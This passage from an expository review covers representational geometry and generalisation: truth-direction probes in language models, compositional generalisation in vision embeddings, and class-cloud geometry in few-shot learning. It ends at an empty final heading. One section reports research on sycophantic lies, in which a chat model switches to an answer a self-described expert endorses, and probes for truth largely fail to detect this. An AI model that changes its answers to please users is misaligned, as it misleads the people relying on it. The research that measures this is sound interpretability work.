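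Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on plain statements about cities, and from layer 4 onwards these were almost perfect on other plain statements. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones, but in the middle layers they ranked them well. The lengths of the general and polarity-sensitive directions changed correspondingly. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction dominated. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2, where the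 directions for plain and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, then aligned.

The reversal is good evidence that geometry can determine which of two competing categories a probe generalises. The sentences, labels and training method are the same at layer 7 as in the middle layers, and only the representation differs. Later layers may also contain information that earlier ones lack, so the layers may differ in more than geometry. But a lack of information cannot explain an AUROC of 0, because reversing the probe's answers would give an almost perfect classifier. For this probe, the privileged category changes from association in the early layers to truth in the later ones.

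Poulis and colleagues also found that transfer was limited in the later layers. They trained probes to check statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France". On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before a simple fact, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. But such questions improved transfer from sums to facts. Without a question, probes trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on facts, and those trained on two-step sums did much worse. With a question, the averages were 1.00 for one-step sums and 0.96 for two-step sums.

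### Right angles between tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was correct, using seven sets of questions that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. The correctness of a model's own answer is a different category from the truth of a statement it reads, since a model may be wrong without representing that it is wrong.

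Most probes transferred poorly. Those for three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on one another's data, while those for biology and mathematics were isolated. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call this near-orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. More similar probes transferred better, though cosine similarity accounted for only 35% of the variation in how much performance fell.

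They also trained sparse probes, which put zero weight on most coordinates, and found that probes for different tasks used mostly different coordinates. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when several coordinates carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe may pick any of them. Two probes can therefore use different coordinates and still track the same property.

In the study's most important test, which does not depend on angles, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of the tasks and tested it on the seventh. This is cross-condition generalisation with whole tasks as the conditions. Performance still fell substantially on every held-out task. They also used labelled examples from the seventh task to find the best weighted combination of the six separate probes, but even this did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task alone.

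Near-orthogonal codes can still support transfer. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded from neurons while people steered a figure on a screen to chase moving prey. The ten leading directions for the steered figure's position captured 70.7% of the variation in the neurons' maps of that position, but only 12.4% of the variation in their maps of the prey's position. Linear decoders trained on the position of one figure still worked on another. A small overlap can be enough if it lies in the right directions, so the angle between two codes does not determine whether a learner can generalise from one to the other.

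### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that the positive and negative findings are compatible. On their view, a model's representation contains some directions that mark truth in every domain, some that mark it in only one, and others in between. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, and five types of truth:

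- *Definitional*, such as a triangle having three sides.
- *Empirical*, such as the boiling point of water.
- *Logical*, such as what follows from two given premises.
- *Fictional*, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor.
- *Ethical*, where the statement says whether a described action is wrong.

Probes trained on any one of these types transferred well to the other four, but they failed on *sycophantic* lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question on its own, then again after a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and endorsed a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. The control used the same question and biography, but the user endorsed the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the user in both cases. Probes trained on the five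 truth types distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

One possible explanation is that some of these answers are not lies. The model might treat an expert's opinion as evidence and represent the new answer as correct, in which case a truth probe should not react. The model was indeed more likely to switch when it was less confident. But Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the questions the model had first answered correctly, or only those it had answered confidently. This makes the explanation less likely but does not exclude it, since a claim of expertise can also change a correct opinion.

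In another dataset, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five truth types. Ying and colleagues treat this as a failure of transfer, but a probe that followed literal truth would also score below 0.5, because its training labels were reversed, so the result is partly evidence for a shared direction.

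A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on one domain fail to find it.

They also compared chat models with their base models, the same networks before the additional training that turns them into assistants. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70-billion- and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the chat versions, the figures were 0.62 and 0.59. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar decline in alignment, but only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together in these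 models.

Finally, they tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They added a multiple of each direction to the activity of one layer in the 8-billion-parameter model, a technique called *steering*, and measured how much more probable the model made the right answer to a factual question than a wrong one. On average, directions specific to one domain raised the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 5% (0.05 in log odds), and the general direction lowered them by about 7% (0.07 in log odds). These effects are small. The general direction may have lowered the odds because it partly reflects sycophancy, which matters little for factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered them even more.

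Marks and Tegmark had obtained much larger effects with a different task, in which the model labelled statements as true or false. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, a direction taken from plain and negated statements about cities moved the model's labels for false statements about Spanish words 85% of the way to those for true ones. However, a direction taken from likely and unlikely text moved them 70% of the way, so a large effect does not show that a direction represents truth in particular. A direction may also affect how a model judges statements without affecting which facts it recalls.

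### A similarity that describes transfer without forecasting it

Ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer only moderately well in Ying and colleagues' experiments. In a straight-line fit, it accounted for 56% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains. They raised this to 98% with *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, which takes into account how much the test data vary in each direction. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

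w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair varies together. If every coordinate has the same variance and none are correlated, the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine.

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary cosine is 0, because 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98. The probes' weights on the second coordinate have opposite signs, but that coordinate varies so little compared with the first that the probes rank examples almost identically. The representations in this study have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions. Two probes can therefore look nearly orthogonal because they differ in thousands of directions that barely affect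 their scores.

The Mahalanobis cosine of two probes equals the correlation between their scores on the test data. A probe's score for a statement x is w·x plus a constant. Over the test data, the variance of this score is wᵀΣw, and the covariance of two probes' scores is w_AᵀΣw_B. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation coefficient, which is also the formula for the Mahalanobis cosine.

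This makes the fit of 98% much less surprising. One of the two probes comes from the target domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so another probe that gives similar scores must also do well. In a textbook case, the relation between score correlation and AUROC is nearly a straight line. Suppose true and false statements are equally common and form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, and the target domain's own probe is the best possible linear one, with an AUROC of 0.98. Probes whose scores have correlations of 0, 0.54 and 0.85 with it then have AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92, all within 0.01 of a straight line from 0.5 at no correlation to 1 at perfect correlation. Ying and colleagues found the same tight relation in simulations with artificial data, with a fit of at least 95.7%. The relation seems to be mainly a property of linear classifiers, and it would hold for many categories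 besides truth.

It also can't be used to forecast transfer to a new domain. Computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from that domain, and anyone who has such a probe can test the transfer directly or use that probe instead. The ordinary cosine has the same limitation. Unlabelled statements from the new domain are enough to calculate how far two existing probes agree, but the probes may agree and both be wrong. For example, two early-layer probes that follow association would agree about negated statements and rank them backwards.

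### One direction, many, or a spectrum

A probe trained jointly on several domains can succeed even if the domains do not share a direction. Suppose that truth varies only along the first coordinate in one domain and only along the second in another. A probe with weights (1, 1) then works in both, although a probe trained on either domain alone would be useless in the other. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of their separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. They took this as a sign that the directions are orthogonal, reasoning that overlapping probes would interfere with one another. But probes that point the same way can also be added without harm, so the result is equally consistent with a shared direction. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones, which would explain why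 steering along the general direction did not help.

Evidence for a single truth direction has to come from domains left out of training. Such evidence exists for plain and negated statements on new topics and for the five truth types. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds to it. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on others, while those trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly to new tasks. Azizian and colleagues' six-task probes did not transfer this way, perhaps because six tasks are too few to cancel out what is peculiar to each, or because the correctness of a model's own answers is less uniform than the truth of simple statements.

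The case for many separate truth directions rests on failures of transfer, and the angles between directions add little evidence. Ying and colleagues extracted five directions, each at right angles to the others, and each marked truth well in all of their domains. Probes along any two of these would have an ordinary cosine of 0 even though they track the same category. Some of the transfer failures also reflect different uses of the word "truth". It has been applied to true statements, to correct answers from a model, and to answers that match what the model said before a user expressed an opinion. These categories overlap, but a direction that works for one need not work for the others.

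Erasure experiments give the better evidence for a spectrum. Ying and colleagues removed the part of the representation that let a linear probe detect one type of truth, then trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still worked on their own types and on some others, but failed on the rest. A single truth direction would not produce this pattern, because removing it would disable every probe, and neither would fully separate directions, because probes would not transfer between types. In a separate analysis, they removed the general directions and found others that marked truth in one domain but performed close to chance in others.

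The spectrum hypothesis therefore fits the results best, but it is also the easiest of the three to fit because it allows any mixture of successes and failures. When Ying and colleagues modelled the transfer and erasure results together, the best solution gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. Different domains, or a different layer, might well give different weights. A stronger version of the hypothesis would predict which domains share a direction, but the Mahalanobis cosine cannot provide that prediction.

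## Recognising new combinations of familiar properties

A truth probe has to generalise one property to new subjects, but recognising ordinary scenes requires generalising many properties at once, in whatever combination they occur. *Compositional generalisation* is the ability to recognise familiar properties in combinations that never occurred in training. For example, a model trained on red squares and blue circles should classify a blue square as both blue and square.

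Training data cannot cover every combination. Ten yes/no properties already have 1,024 combinations, and even LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of such plausible pairs as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", as Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) point out in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*

### Four corners

Suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for red and 1 for blue, and the second is −1 for circles and 1 for squares. If a linear probe for "blue" is trained only on red squares, at (−1, 1), and blue circles, at (1, −1), the best boundary is the diagonal halfway between them. A blue square, at (1, 1), lies on that diagonal because the training examples fit "circle" as well as they fit "blue".

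Adding red circles, at (−1, −1), makes the probe classify the blue square correctly. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss approaches the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. This boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the shortest line segment between the two classes' convex hulls. Here that segment runs from the red circle to the blue circle, so the boundary does not depend on shape.

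There are seven ways to split the four corners into two groups. The table shows how the probe classifies each corner after training on the other three.

| Category | Linearly readable from all four corners? | Missing corner classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Yes | 4 times out of 4 |
| Square | Yes | 4 out of 4 |
| A single corner, such as "blue square" (four such splits) | Yes | 1 out of 4 |
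| Exactly one of "blue" and "square" | No | 0 out of 4 |

A probe can separate blue squares from everything else if its training examples include all four combinations of colour and shape. But if red squares are missing, the remaining examples are consistent with sorting by shape alone, and the probe wrongly classifies a red square as a blue one.

The last category, blue circles and red squares, is an exclusive or (XOR), like "dog with a red corner or cat with a yellow one". No linear probe can detect it, because its members again sit at diagonally opposite corners.

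This geometry does not make the learner better overall. Counting reversed labels, there are 14 labellings, and putting every corner or no corner in the category adds two more. Over all 16, the probe gets 32 of the 64 missing corners right, exactly the 50% that Wolpert's theorem requires. The representation privileges "blue" and "square" but makes generalisation worse for XOR.

Small changes to the geometry can remove the advantage. If the blue square moves from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1), a probe trained on the other three corners still classifies it as blue. If it moves to (−0.5, 1), the probe classifies it as red, even though "blue" is still linearly readable: a boundary at −0.75 on the colour coordinate separates both blue points from both red ones. A property can therefore be linearly readable without carrying over to new combinations.

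### Three requirements and a theorem

The four corners form a neat square because the example put them there. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that a much more general set of requirements forces the same arrangement. They describe inputs by a grid of k properties, which they call concepts. The representation stays fixed, and a separate linear readout for each property learns from some of the combinations. They then require three things:

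- *Divisibility*: every combination has some region of the space that the readouts assign to it.
- *Transferability*: readouts trained on any permitted training set classify every combination correctly.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different permitted sets give every input the same probabilities.

The theorem covers yes/no properties and two rules for which training sets are permitted. The first rule permits every set that contains exactly one more than half of the possible combinations. The second permits every set made up of one anchor combination and all the combinations that differ from it in exactly one property. With ten properties, a training set contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations under the first rule and 11 under the second. With two properties, it contains three of the four under either rule, as in the example.

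If the three requirements hold under either rule, the representation of each combination is a sum of parts, one for each property:

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

The part of the representation for colour depends only on the colour, the part for shape only on the shape, and so on. The difference between the parts for a property's two values, such as blue minus red, is at right angles to the corresponding difference for every other property. Each property then has a parallelism score of 1. Conversely, any representation with this structure meets all three requirements.

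The proof, which Uselis and colleagues write out for the anchor sets, has four steps:

1. In an anchor set, exactly one example differs from the rest in colour. It must be one of the examples nearest the colour boundary, so its score is exactly 1 or −1 (the proof scales all scores this way). By stability, the boundary is the same for every training set. Every combination is the odd one out in some set, so every combination has a colour score of exactly 1 or −1.
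2. The shortest line from the odd one out to the other examples ends at some weighted average of the anchor and the examples that differ from it in shape, size and so on. Making the odd one out the new anchor gives a second such line, and stability makes the two lines equal in length and parallel.
3. If the average gave any weight to an example with a different shape, the shape score would have to change in one direction along the first line and in the opposite direction along the second. Parallel lines cannot do that, so the line ends at the anchor itself. Changing only the colour therefore always moves the representation by the same amount in the same direction, which makes the representation a sum of parts.
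4. Changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so the shape step is at right angles to the colour step.

Divisibility also requires a minimum number of dimensions. Three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so a plane cannot give each of the eight combinations of three yes/no properties its own region. In general, k properties need at least k dimensions, however many values each property has.

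### How additive are real vision models?

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in more than two dozen pretrained image networks. Most belong to the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn to match images with captions, and the rest to the DINO family, which learns from images alone. The main test images came from three datasets, each covering every combination of its properties. One has 39,168 rendered scenes, one for each combination of 68 characters, 64 backgrounds, three sizes and three textures.

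To estimate the part for a value such as "large", they averaged the representations of all images with that value. They then measured R², the share of the variation in the representations that the sums of these parts account for. Before measuring it, they restricted the representations to the directions that linear probes for the properties use, and gave those directions equal variance. Without equal variance, a few high-variance directions can inflate R². In an artificial example, a representation with no information about one of its two properties had an R² of 0.991 before the adjustment and 0.564 after it.

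The pretrained networks had an R² of about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, so they are partly additive. The remaining variation was substantial and spread over many directions, with no sign of a second simple structure.

The parts for different properties were also close to orthogonal. The average absolute cosine was between 0.09 and 0.12 for values of different properties and between 0.53 and 0.55 for values of the same property. A low cosine is weak evidence by itself, because even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in a space of many dimensions (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). An untrained network provides a more informative comparison, and its average across properties was 0.32. The difference between same-property and different-property cosines was much smaller on a set of images described by an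 adjective and a noun. For one CLIP model, the average was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective.

Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on a different 10%. The most relevant result for generalisation is that networks with a higher R² were more accurate on the new combinations. This was true for all three sets of images, and an untrained network scored lowest on both measures. The pattern held when the probes trained on anything from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, though accuracy levelled off where it was nearly perfect. It also held when CLIP-style models classified images using the representations of phrases such as "a picture of a large object" instead of trained probes.

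This supports the claim that additive structure and compositional generalisation occur together. It does not show that one causes the other, because a better network could score higher on both for some other reason. Both measures also depend on the probes. R² depends on which directions the probes use, and it rose when they were trained on more combinations, although the ranking of the networks stayed the same.

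The 2025 study by the same group comes closer to establishing a cause by training networks from scratch on controlled data. Uselis and colleagues gave two properties n values each and showed the network only a few combinations for each value. Accuracy on new combinations improved with more values and more training combinations, but not with more images of the same combinations. Networks trained with little variety relied on spurious features. With more variety they could tell the values apart, but their representations became additive only when variety was high. The data changed both the geometry and the accuracy, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of geometry either. The group also chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations, which makes the results optimistic.

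Additive structure would at least explain how so few examples could be enough. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations, but 19 well-chosen ones determine all the parts, and adding the parts gives the other 81.

### How much depends on stability

The proof relies mainly on stability, which is a much stronger requirement than classifying new combinations correctly. In the version of the example with the blue square at (0.5, 1), the representation is not additive, because the step from red to blue is 2 units long for circles and 1.5 for squares. Probes for colour and shape trained on any three corners still classify the fourth correctly. They fail only the stability requirement, because the blue square's colour score is 0.5 when it is missing from the training set and 1 when it is present.

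So a model can recognise every new combination without the geometry described as required in the paper's title. Uselis and colleagues give more extreme cases, in which linear probes classify every combination perfectly even though R² is as low as 0.32. They defend stability as a guard against such brittle arrangements, where boundaries may pass very close to the data. They accept that stability may hold only approximately in practice. A theorem about approximate stability would be more useful, because no real model meets the exact condition.

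The fixed scale of the scores is also an idealisation. When classes are separable, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, which pushes all the probabilities towards 0 or 1. After long training, two readouts with different boundaries could therefore give nearly the same probabilities for every example.

The theorem also assumes that the representation stays fixed while readouts learn from many alternative training sets, but CLIP learned its representation once, from one collection of data. Most of the measured properties have more than two values, so those tests use a natural extension of the theorem that Uselis and colleagues did not prove.

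The restriction to linear readouts is easier to defend, because most classifiers end in a linear layer and we can count everything before it as part of the representation. But the theorem then constrains only the last hidden layer. Earlier layers could store colour and shape in any form that later layers can convert into the one the theorem requires.

Some tasks require knowing which property belongs to which object. If the representation of a two-object scene is the sum of the parts for red, blue, square and circle, a red square beside a blue circle has the same representation as a blue square beside a red circle. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their grid leaves out this information, a difficulty known as the binding problem.

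### Which properties go on the grid?

The theorem specifies the geometry needed for a set of properties that people have already chosen. The four corners can also be described by shape and a made-up property, "odd", which applies to blue circles and red squares. The theorem also applies to this grid, but no representation can meet the requirements for both grids, because "blue" is the XOR of "odd" and "square". The theorem gives no reason to prefer one set of properties over the other, and the same symmetry holds between Goodman's two vocabularies.

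This problem also arises in practice. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a language model trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Each description can be derived from the other if one knows whose turn it is, since "black" is the XOR of "mine" and "white to move". The researchers first probed for colour, which is the compound property in the network's representation. That representation suits the task, because the same rules apply to whichever player is moving.

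However, language models often make XORs linearly readable as well. Marks reported this in 2024, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses the observation and the threat it poses to probes. If a probe for "blue" is trained only on circles, colour and XOR change together in its training data, so it relies on both. But blue squares are not in the XOR category. As with truth and the word "not", the probe carries over to squares only if the representation varies more with colour than with XOR.

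The size of an XOR in the representation therefore matters more than whether a probe can read it. In the small network that *Compressed Computation* analyses, reading an XOR requires weights about 2.4 times as large as reading a single input, so a probe with a penalty on large weights would tend to favour the single input. This would explain how probes can generalise to new combinations in models where XORs are also readable. However, this evidence comes from a toy network, and it doesn't explain why large language models would represent the simpler properties at a larger scale.

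### The linear representation hypothesis

Uselis and colleagues present their theorem as a reason to expect the *linear representation hypothesis* to hold. This is the widespread idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. The hypothesis grew out of work on word representations, in which the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Even for words, the evidence depended on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word representations, solved 75% of such analogies on earlier tests but under 30% on a larger and more varied one.

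The hypothesis has a strong form, in which all features are directions, and a weak form, in which some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a strong version is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, and Lee and colleagues list several exceptions:

- Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles.
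- They place numbers on a spiral when adding them.
- A recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, stored the position of each item in concentric layers, like an onion.

Representations arranged in a circle privilege different categories than those arranged in a straight line. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, one straight cut can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

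These exceptions do not contradict the theorem, which restricts how the parts for different properties combine but not how the values of one property are arranged. A representation could still be the sum of a point on a circle for the day and a point on a line for the temperature. In a CLIP model, Uselis and colleagues found that size followed a nearly straight path and the orientation of a shape followed a curve in two dimensions. The theorem therefore supports only part of the linear representation hypothesis, because it gives no reason to expect a single direction for a property with many values.

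Linear structure may also have sources other than compositional generalisation. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derive it from learning to predict text, under assumptions about the hidden concepts that generate the text. Lee and colleagues also cite evidence that the linear maps from subjects to answers, which work for capitals but fail for company bosses, tend to appear when the subject and answer often occur together in the training data. Linear structure in a model is therefore poor evidence that the model generalises to new combinations.

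The number of features a model can hold depends on how many combinations it must handle. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear storage and linear reading allow exponentially more features than neurons. The result from Uselis and colleagues requires at least one dimension per property. The two results are compatible only because the Uselis result requires every combination to be readable. A model with more features than dimensions must leave some combinations unreadable, and which ones it can lose without harm depends on its training data.

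Lee and colleagues object that the weak form of the hypothesis, which covers only "some" features, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of them. They propose that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and data for every claim, and state whether the feature is merely readable or the model also uses it. The layer matters because proofs of linear structure in language models mostly concern the last layer, but experimenters usually find it most clearly in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

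## Tight and spread-out classes

Directions and sums of parts describe where a typical example of a category lies. Real examples scatter around that point, and the scatter also affects how well a learner can extend the category. A *class cloud* is the set of representations of all examples of one class (many papers call it an object manifold). It can be tight or loose, and can spread mainly along one direction, like a cigar, or along many, like a ball.

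### Learning a category from five pictures

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested an image network, ResNet50, on categories it had never seen. The network had learned to recognise 1,000 categories, and the test used 1,000 others, such as coatis and numbats. They left the network unchanged and added a *prototype classifier*, which averages the representations of a few labelled examples from each of two categories and gives a new picture the label of the nearer average. Its average accuracy across pairs of categories was 98.6% with five examples of each category and 92.0% with one. The same classifier was only about 50% to 65% accurate on raw pixels or on an untrained network.

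The theory behind the experiment predicts the error for each pair of categories. For test pictures from category a, with b as the alternative and m labelled examples of each, the main terms are:

SNR = ½ · [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D·m) + O_b/m + O_a]

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. The predicted error is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds it, so an SNR of 0 gives 50% and an SNR of 2 gives about 2%. The other symbols describe the clouds:

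- R² is the average squared distance of a cloud's points from its centre.
- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R_a².
- D is the dimension of cloud a, or roughly how many directions it spreads along. It is the squared sum of the variances along the cloud's main directions, divided by the sum of their squares. Equal variances in four directions give 4, while variances of 9 and 1 in two directions give about 1.2.
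- O_a and O_b measure how much each cloud varies along the line between the centres.

Suppose that S is 0.5, which means the centres are closer together than a typical point is to its own centre. Suppose also that the clouds are equally large, the overlaps are zero and the learner has one example of each category. The predicted error is then 31% if D is 4, 16% if D is 16 and 2.3% if D is 64.

Higher dimension helps because the classifier compares distances. When a cloud spreads along a single line, a new point may be near or far from the labelled example by chance, and this can outweigh the difference between the categories. When the cloud spreads along many independent directions, these chance differences mostly cancel, so any two points in it are about equally far apart and even a small gap between the centres is detectable.

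More examples have the same effect as a higher dimension, since D and m appear as a product. Four examples with a dimension of 16 give the same error as one example with a dimension of 64, and with hundreds of examples the dimension hardly matters. But no number of examples reduces the overlap O_a. If cloud a stretches towards b, some of its members will always lie nearer b's centre. A classifier that used the spread as well as the centres to choose its boundary could avoid these errors if the clouds were linearly separable.

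A difference in radius between two categories makes the errors lopsided. A single example from a loose cloud is usually far from the cloud's other members, so a learner with few examples tends to extend the tighter category too far and give them its label. For two flowering plants, one-shot accuracy was 87% on pictures of prairie gentian and 44% on pictures of plumbago, below the 50% expected from guessing. The bias shrinks as the number of examples grows.

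Suppose one grue-like category contains coatis photographed before some date and numbats photographed after it, and another contains the rest. If both animals are equally common in both periods and the date leaves no trace in the representation, the two clouds coincide. The signal and the bias in the formula are then zero, and the error is 50% however many examples the learner gets. A prototype classifier can extend such a category to new examples only if the representation also separates the two periods.

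Sorscher and colleagues found that the predicted errors closely matched the measured ones in networks and in recordings from 168 neurons in macaque visual cortex. But the brain and the networks reached similar accuracy in different ways. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied the theory to brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. They found that differences in accuracy across human visual cortex came from the distance between centres, while differences across most network layers came from dimension.

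This is the most detailed account so far of why one new category takes fewer examples to learn than another. But applying the formula requires measuring the clouds of the new categories first, which takes many labelled pictures. Like the cumulative power curve in kernel theory, it is therefore more useful for explaining why a category was easy to learn than for predicting which categories will be easy.

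### From objects to rules

The theory also works for abstract relations. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, trained four kinds of network on rows of three pictures. Each row followed one of 40 rules, such as "the shape stays constant". The networks were trained on 35 of the rules and tested on the other five, so a network might be tested on "constant shape" after training on "constant number". In each test, the network was given a row that followed a new rule and had to pick which of two other rows followed the same rule. Its answer was the row whose representation was nearer to that of the first row.

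The formula again predicted the errors well. However, differences between progression, arithmetic and logical rules depended mainly on the signal and had no consistent relation to dimension. As the signal rose during training, the dimension fell, because the networks squeezed the clouds of all the rules, including the new ones, towards the 35 or so directions that distinguished the training rules.

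Shang and colleagues then trained the best network to maximise the SNR of the training rules directly. Its error on new rules was 16.2%, against 22.7% for a standard method that pulls examples towards their class prototype. The dimension was higher than after ordinary cross-entropy training, but the error was not significantly different, perhaps because the signal was somewhat lower.

### Where the spread points

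A class can be spread out and still easy to recognise if its examples vary in directions that don't cause classification errors. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) studied this in 36 models of images, text and sound in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*. Their results concern familiar classes, because they used classes with many labelled examples. In the image model DINOv3, 89 classes had almost the same radius relative to the distance of their centre from the origin, yet accuracy on them ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%.

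To find out what caused the errors, they rotated each cloud at random around its own centre. This preserves the size of every cloud and the distances between the centres, but the spread no longer points towards other classes. Accuracy in DINOv3 rose from 85.5% to 100%. This is strong evidence that the direction of the spread caused the prototype classifier's errors, because nothing else it could use had changed. The rotation can't be used to improve a model, because it requires already knowing each new picture's class.

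The harmful spread points towards only a few rival classes. For a typical class among the 1,000, about 14 other classes accounted for the strongest competitor in 90% of the examples, and a single rival accounted for more than half. The main rivals of "leopard" were snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah. Some rivals were things that appear alongside the class, such as "plate" for king crab and "stage" for flute.

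In the Qwen3 family of language models, accuracy at predicting words rose from 41% in the smallest model to 57% in the largest, even though the classes became more spread out, with their average radius growing from 1.98 to 2.20. As accuracy improved, the spread pointed more towards the class's own centre and less towards rival classes.

### When classes shrink to points

Training a network to sort items into classes tends to draw the representations of each class closer together. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes the extreme case, *neural collapse*, in which the representations of each class gather around a single point, the class centres become equally far apart, and the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest centre. This separation can help a system detect that an input belongs to no known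 class, but detecting an unfamiliar class is easier than learning to recognise its members.

Collapse on the training pictures may not extend to new pictures of the same classes, and the review *Neural Collapse* (2022) cites networks that collapsed in training but differed in test accuracy. If collapse does extend to new pictures, the network loses finer distinctions within each class. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example with ten kinds of picture in two groups of five, "animals" and "objects". If a network learns only the two groups and collapses completely, it maps every picture to one of two points. A classifier later trained on those points can give each point only one label, so it gets at most two of the ten kinds right, or 20%.

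Exact collapse would also remove any preference among ways of grouping the trained classes. If all the centres are equally far apart, cats are no closer to dogs than to trucks. A learner given dogs as members of a new category and trucks as non-members then has no basis for including cats. The leftover spread that causes errors on familiar classes may therefore help with new categories, since the spread of the leopard cloud towards jaguars reflects a real similarity.

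Compression starts well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear probe to every layer. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network, the probe at layer 7 reached 98% of the final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the *tunnel*, mostly compressed the representation until it varied along about as many directions as there were classes.

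They then trained new probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, a related collection. In most of the networks, the probes did best on the last layer before the tunnel, and their accuracy fell through the tunnel along with the number of directions. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and did worse on new classes, but the number of training pictures made little difference. Layers differ in more than compression, so the parallel decline does not prove that compression lowers accuracy. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) considers collapse in the middle layers the likely cause, but suggests that the tunnel effect may be weaker in networks trained on large datasets.

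### Forecasting which networks will fail

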